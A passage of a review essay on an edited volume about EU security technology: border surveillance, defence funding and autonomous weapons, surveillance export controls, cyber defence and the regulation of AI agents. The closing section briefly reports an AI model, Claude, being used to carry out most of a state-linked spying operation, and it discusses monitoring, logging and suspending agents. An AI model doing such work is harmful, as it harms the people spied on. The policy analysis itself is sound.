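He also goes too far in treating uses at home and abroad as nearly the same. He applies Didier Bigo's idea of the "ban-opticon", surveillance that picks out certain people in order to exclude them. On this view, guards who keep a protester away from a summit and soldiers who kill a suspected insurgent are both "banning" someone. The surveillance methods are similar, but being kept away from a summit is far less serious than being killed.

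### Who designs the border?

In 2010 Catherine Ashton, then the EU's foreign policy chief, said that the same drones and sensors could serve military operations abroad and spot illegal immigrants at Europe's borders. In chapter 9, Clemens Binder looks at how the EU chose which border technology to develop. The EU's research programmes spent more than €40 million a year on border surveillance, much of it for EUROSUR, through which national authorities and the border agency Frontex share surveillance data, and ETIAS, which screens visa-free travellers before they arrive.

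Binder compares the Commission's 2014–2020 calls for research proposals with papers from two sources of industry advice. One was the European Organisation for Security, a lobby group with 40 members. The other was the Protection and Security Advisory Group, whose members were appointed by the Commission and included several people from security companies. The group's mandate let members join projects under the programme they advised on, which was an obvious conflict of interest.

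The papers and the calls described the same ideal border, which Binder calls "free movement for some". Trusted travellers would cross almost without stopping, while technology would identify risky people before they arrived. He treats this vision as a sociotechnical imaginary.

Similar wording cannot show who influenced whom. The Commission's call for 2014–2015 used the term "bona-fide" passengers before the advisory group published its vision in 2016, but the lobby group had made similar proposals in 2009. The later calls offer stronger evidence, because they dropped the first call's aim of improving technology for search and rescue at sea, an aim missing from the industry papers. Industry pressure may explain this, but so may tougher migration politics after 2015.

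Csernatoni makes a related case in *Constructing the EU's High-Tech Borders* (2018), an article on Frontex and drones. Frontex presented drones as an affordable and efficient way to watch long frontiers. After examining several EU-backed projects, she concluded that industry was driving much of the work and that drones brought a military bias to border control. She also saw them as a supposed cure for the results of failed migration policies. In *Technological Efficiency and Defense Cooperation in the European Drone Sector* (2019), she turned to defence, where dual-use drones were a key part of the EU's attempt to increase its military capabilities through research funding. Drone technology therefore moved in both directions, with border agencies adopting a military tool and EU funding for dual-use research partly serving defence.

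### Is the EU militarising?

Some scholars and campaigners see all this as the militarisation of a union that once described itself as a civilian power. Their worries grew after the Commission proposed the EDF in 2016, and in 2018 focused on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. That May the news site EUobserver reported that "killer robot" projects could qualify for EDF money. Protesters demonstrated at the EDA's annual conference, which that year was about autonomous systems. They feared that the EU would subsidise such weapons and help start an arms race.

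The critics won a partial victory in the 2021 regulation, which bars EDF money for lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over decisions to select and attack people. It still permits work on defences against such weapons, and it lets companies use EU money to make drones more autonomous in other ways, such as navigation or flying in swarms.

The book's editors report the charge of militarisation without answering it directly, but their account of governance suggests that no single military plan lies behind these policies. Governments, companies, EU institutions and experts all shape them, often with conflicting aims. Calcara's chapter supports this by showing that Gahler's amendment got around a reluctant Commission, and that the Greens and the left-wing group in Parliament opposed parts of the programme.

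The editors' explanation is a good answer to anyone who imagines a plot, but most critics' arguments don't depend on one. The EU can become more military through separate decisions, each with its own industrial or budgetary reason. Explaining how the change happened also doesn't settle whether it was good. Supporters of the fund can reply that Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made European military capability far more urgent than it looked to critics in 2018.

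### The civil–military line in 2026

The EU now funds defence research openly and on a large scale. The EDF had €1.006 billion available for its 2026 calls and received a record 612 proposals, 49 per cent more than the year before (The Brussels Times, *EU Defence Fund sees record project proposals under 2026 funding calls*, 2026). Ukrainian organisations could apply for the first time. In July the Commission presented five joint defence projects to encourage governments to work together (Euronews, *Commission unveils five joint defence projects to spur EU teamwork*, 2026).

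The EU made a bigger break with the past in June, when it extended its research and innovation funding to defence and opened a €100 million call to help defence companies grow (EUbusiness, *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call*, 2026). Even the EDF had kept military research in a separate programme. The same month, the EU and Ukraine announced €343 million for dual-use technologies and the defence industry (Singsit, *EU and Ukraine unveil $391m initiatives to support dual-use technologies*, 2026).

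Drones are a priority in this spending. Clapp reports that the EDF set aside €68 million for defences against drones in 2023 and more than €200 million for drones in 2024. The best-known project is the Eurodrone, a large surveillance aircraft that Airbus, Dassault and Leonardo are developing for France, Germany, Spain and Italy. It received about €100 million from the EU in 2021, and the Commission allocated another €100 million for a drone of this type in 2024. The programme began in 2015, and when Clapp wrote, the first flight was due in January 2027 and might be delayed further. Ukraine, by comparison, had raised its production target to four million drones a year. The Eurodrone may reduce Europe's dependence on foreign surveillance aircraft, but it resembles the expensive equipment Augustine joked about more than the cheap drones that changed the war.

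Military drones still come under international law, not the EU's drone rules or the AI Act. The European Parliament supports defence innovation but has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and for human control over every lethal decision. It cannot impose either measure on national armies. A UN report suggested that a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, may already have operated autonomously during fighting in Libya in 2020.

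On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write the text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments did not decide whether the rules would be binding, and that the United States and Russia have both resisted binding ones. For now, the EDF's condition on human control binds only projects that take the fund's money.

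## How the EU handles cyber-surveillance, cybersecurity and cyber defence

European companies also sell surveillance technology to governments outside the EU. During the Arab Spring of 2011, journalists revealed that governments in the region had used such technology, much of it European, to spy on activists. In Bahrain, interrogators then tortured some of those activists. In chapter 5, Maximiliano Vila Seoane examines how the EU, which promises to defend human rights worldwide, tried to control this trade.

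### Selling surveillance tools abroad

Cyber-surveillance tools secretly monitor people's communications or extract data from their devices. A police force may use one lawfully to investigate a kidnapping, and a secret service may use the same product against journalists. In 2016 the campaign group Privacy International counted 528 companies selling electronic surveillance technology worldwide, 279 of them in the EU and 122 in the United States. Vila Seoane concludes that the EU had more than half the market and could achieve a lot by regulating its own companies. But the number of companies is a poor measure of sales, and 104 of the 279 were British, so after Brexit only about a third of the companies on the list were in the EU.

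The EU already controlled exports of dual-use goods. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2021), a main aim of these controls was to keep such goods out of programmes for weapons of mass destruction. A company that wants to export an item on the EU's control list needs a licence, usually from its national authority, which considers how the buyer will use the item. The EU bases the list on international agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 governments voluntarily coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. Such lists tend to fall behind fast-moving technology, so governments add what SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, calls "catch-all controls", which require a licence for an unlisted product if the buyer is likely to misuse it.

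In 2016 the Commission proposed classifying tools that could be used to violate human rights as dual-use items. It also wanted a European list that went beyond the Wassenaar one, and a catch-all clause for unlisted tools. A coalition of campaign groups had asked for much of this the year before. A leaked draft had also covered biometric systems, location trackers and equipment for inspecting internet traffic, but the Commission dropped these in response to companies' complaints that the list was too broad.

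Parliament backed the plan in January 2018, when 571 of 629 members voted to open negotiations. The trade association DigitalEurope still objected that companies could not judge how every foreign buyer would behave, and that buyers would go to suppliers elsewhere. Many governments agreed, and nine of them, including Italy, Sweden and the United Kingdom, argued that a separate EU list would be "symbolic rather than preventative". In 2019 the Council adopted a negotiating position that removed all the new controls on cyber-surveillance.

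Germany had led the push for tighter controls, and Vila Seoane attributes its reversal to industry lobbying and a change of minister. In March 2018 the economy ministry passed from the Social Democrats to the Christian Democrats, who he thinks were more willing to defend industry. The dates only partly support this explanation, because Germany had already given up the catch-all clause in a joint paper that January, apparently to win over governments that opposed every new measure. The change of minister better explains why Germany later gave up the European list as well.

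Vila Seoane uses this history to ask what kind of power the EU is. Ian Manners argued in 2002 that the EU influences the world by spreading norms such as democracy and human rights. Chad Damro put more weight on its large market, which gives European rules effects far beyond Europe, and on the interest groups that fight over those rules. Arnout Geeraert and Edith Drieskens combine the two ideas in the term "Normative Market Europe". The EU usually starts from its values, but it can spread them through its market only if its governments agree. The export case complicates this, because the governments did agree by 2019, but on rejecting the new controls.

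### The 2021 export law in practice

The negotiations produced new controls, although Vila Seoane had feared they might not. Regulation 2021/821, in force since September 2021, contains a catch-all clause and requires an annual public report on cyber-surveillance exports. National authorities must also consider the risk of repression when they decide on a licence.

However, the law has no separate European list, and the catch-all clause depends heavily on the exporter. For example, a company that wants to sell an unlisted facial recognition system abroad must tell the authorities if its own checks show that the buyer intends to use the system for repression. The authorities then decide whether the sale needs a licence. As Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) points out, it is not in the company's interest to report such findings.

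Authorities rarely refuse a licence. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026) lists 293 authorisations and 13 refusals for 2024, compared with 330 and 20 the year before. Companies made 320 applications in 2024, covering 71 destinations, and 233 of those applications were for systems that intercept telecommunications. Companies may not apply for sales they expect the authorities to block, so a low refusal rate doesn't prove that authorities are careless. Judging their decisions would require knowing which tools went where, but the Commission lists tools and destinations separately, under guidelines it agreed with governments in 2024.

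Human Rights Watch therefore asked all 27 governments for their records. Seven supplied them. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among the largest exporters, refused or did not reply. The records show that Bulgaria allowed exports of intrusion software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022, and that Poland allowed exports of interception systems to Rwanda in 2023. The governments of Azerbaijan and Rwanda both have a record of spying on journalists and critics. Poland replied that it had checked for human rights risks and found none. Bulgaria replied that it does not allow exports that conflict with its human rights commitments.

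Human Rights Watch could not show that anyone used these exports for abuse, because the records don't include the names of the products or companies. It also belonged to the coalition that campaigned for the law, so it is not neutral.

Its complaint about the reporting is stronger. The law requires information on applications by item, country and destination, and anyone checking for abuses needs to see these together. The Commission defends the separate lists by saying that so few companies export such tools that combined figures could identify them. That could well happen in a country with a single exporter, but it justifies withholding only some of the combined figures. The contest between rights and business that Vila Seoane describes continued after the law passed, because governments and the Commission still had to agree on how to apply it.

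The idea of a more independent European list also returned in January 2024, when the Commission proposed adding items that international bodies had failed to control because of delays in their decision-making. The European Commission (2026) has since begun evaluating the whole regulation, which gives both sides another chance to change it.

### Whose security?

In chapter 6, André Barrinha turns to security inside the EU. Adapting a question from the political theorist Robert Cox, he asks whom the EU's cybersecurity policy protects and for what purpose. To answer this, he separates a policy's founding period from later adjustments. In the founding period, officials decide what the problem is, whom or what to protect, and who is responsible. He then asks whether the policy improves people's lives.

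The EU set up its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in 2004, but Barrinha treats the 2013 Cybersecurity Strategy as the founding moment. The strategy defined cybersecurity as keeping networks available and intact and the information in them confidential. It divided the work into network security, law enforcement and defence. Officials Barrinha interviewed in Brussels in 2016 regarded privacy as a matter for data protection law, not as part of cybersecurity. The word "privacy" does not appear in the EU's 2017 plan for diplomatic responses to cyberattacks.

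Barrinha answers Cox's question by saying that EU policy mainly protects networks and benefits individuals indirectly. Protecting networks can conflict with protecting individuals. For example, an employer that reads all its staff's messages to detect intruders may make its network safer but reduce its staff's privacy. Under the 2013 definition, this could count as better cybersecurity, and data protection law would have to set a limit. Barrinha is more sympathetic to Privacy International's proposal to treat cybersecurity as a public good, like public health, where people, devices and networks depend on one another for their safety.

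He also finds that policy changed gradually. In 2017 the Commission proposed a permanent mandate for ENISA and common security certificates for digital products, and in 2019 governments created a system for sanctioning cyberattackers. These steps gave the EU more to do but kept the 2013 idea of cybersecurity.

This finding partly reflects his method, because he had only about three years of "adjustment" to study and counted any measure that fitted the original definition as an adjustment. But later events support the finding. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes the EU's 2026 Cybersecurity Package as concentrating on supply chains, crisis coordination and critical infrastructure.

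The narrow definition may not do much harm. The EU's privacy law is among the strictest in the world, and people may not care which department protects them. Barrinha himself leaves the question open and sees a danger in merging the two fields, because officials might start treating privacy as a security problem or use the language of rights to justify other aims.

### Why cyber defence is fragmented

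Cyber defence means protecting the networks that a country's military defence depends on. The EU first took on a role in this with its 2013 strategy, and governments agreed a more detailed framework in 2014. In chapter 7, Delphine Deschaux-Dutard argues that the results have been weak because governments have different "strategic cultures", the beliefs and habits, shaped by history, that guide a country's defence policy.

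France values independence in military matters. In its 2013 defence white paper, it called offensive cyber capabilities a necessity, and it planned to spend more than €1 billion and recruit about 4,000 people. Germany also invested heavily and set up a military cyber command, but it preferred defensive and civilian means. Sweden, Finland and the Baltic states were developing their own responses while relying on NATO, and most other EU members had shown little interest. NATO had treated cyberattacks as a possible trigger for collective defence since 2014, whereas the EU saw them mainly as an economic and social problem.

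Several EU bodies share the work:

- The European Defence Agency helps governments to develop equipment and skills, and runs exercises.
- The EU Military Staff, part of the EU's diplomatic service, writes military concepts and plans communications.
- The European Security and Defence College trains civilian and military staff.
- ENISA and the Commission deal with civilian networks, many of which armed forces also use.

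The first two employed only about a dozen people on cyber defence between them.

This arrangement would come under the most strain after a serious attack. The EU treaties contain a mutual defence clause for armed aggression and a solidarity clause for disasters. But if an attack shut down one country's hospitals, governments might disagree about who was responsible and whether to respond with sanctions or something stronger. Deschaux-Dutard stresses that a joint response would need unanimity.

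She has similar doubts about a Lithuanian-led project to create shared cyber rapid response teams, because every participating country must agree before a team can deploy. She compares the teams to the EU's battle groups, military units that the EU had never used. This comparison proved too pessimistic, since the participating governments activated the teams to help Ukraine in February 2022, just before Russia's full-scale invasion. Unanimity seems easier to reach among a few willing countries than across the whole EU.

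Strategic culture helps to explain why France wanted offensive capabilities and Germany was more cautious, but it explains some of the other differences less well. Deschaux-Dutard puts both countries in the same group, as heavy investors, so her groups reflect spending at least as much as culture. A small country may rely on NATO simply because a cyber command is expensive.

The need for agreement also affects how the EU speaks in public. In chapter 8, Ilan Manor sorted by theme 148 tweets that the EU's diplomatic service published in December 2018 and January 2019. The tweets presented the EU as a single actor with shared values and one foreign minister, but left out many major events as they happened, including terrorist attacks and the Brexit crisis. Manor suggests that the service could not comment until governments had agreed a position. This is plausible, but he did not interview the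 staff who wrote the tweets.

### Has the EU become less fragmented?

Since 2020 the EU has made its civilian rules more uniform. The NIS2 directive of 2022 extended common security duties to more sectors and companies, and the Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since 2025, created a reserve of private specialists who can help after a large attack. National governments still have to carry out much of this, and in November 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for failing to put NIS2 fully into national law by the deadline. In defence, a 2022 EU policy called for closer cooperation between military and civilian cyber bodies but left military forces under national control.

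Csernatoni and Mavrona (2022), in *The Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Nexus*, found the EU's work on AI and cybersecurity "highly fragmented". Four years later Csernatoni and Pawlak still called its cyber posture "institutionally fragmented". Csernatoni co-wrote both, so the judgements are not independent, but they are consistent with the EU's laws. These have reduced the differences in what companies and public bodies must do, while leaving many separate authorities in charge.

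NATO may have done more than the EU to bring national defence policies together. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, so 23 EU members now belong to both organisations. That could make these countries' approaches to cyber defence more alike without giving the EU a larger role.

### AI agents and the gap in Europe's rules

Csernatoni and Pawlak think the EU now has a more basic problem than coordination. They argue that the EU wrote its rules for human attackers and predictable software, and that those rules do not fit AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of actions with little human supervision. In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's model Claude to carry out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of a spying operation.

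Certification is their clearest example. An inspector can test an ordinary program before sale and expect it to behave the same way afterwards. But an agent's behaviour varies with the data it reads and the tools it can use, so one that passes a test today may act less safely in another organisation next month. They want organisations that use agents to limit the agents' access, record their actions, report failures and be able to suspend the agents. ENISA would lead the coordination of reports across Europe.

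The argument is that the EU puts too much weight on AI developers and too little on the organisations that use AI. This is convincing about certification but less so about the law as a whole. The AI Act does require organisations using "high-risk" systems to monitor them and keep logs. But it does not treat agents as a separate category, many office assistants fall outside the high-risk group, and the EU has delayed these duties. One of the examples given is also weaker than it looks. In February 2026 Microsoft confirmed that its Copilot assistant had summarised confidential emails for weeks, despite settings that should have prevented this. The cause was an ordinary coding error, which better testing might have caught.

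Csernatoni and Pawlak also worry that Europe depends on American AI. When they wrote, a US export-control order required Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its most capable models, which in effect disabled the models for all customers. European hospitals or ministries that relied on such a model for their defences could suddenly lose access to it because of a decision in Washington.

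They advise the EU to invest in AI-driven defence, backup systems and fast recovery rather than copy American or Chinese offensive capabilities. Deschaux-Dutard described a similar emphasis on resilience in 2020. The advice is in slight tension with their own warning that absorbing attacks and responding afterwards is becoming harder to sustain, and much depends on whether AI can make detection and recovery fast enough.

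They also call for political approval of high-risk uses and for international limits on autonomous attacks against hospitals and other civilian infrastructure. Because the AI Act exempts military uses, national governments would have to accept such limits themselves. Some, like France, have already decided that they need offensive cyber capabilities.
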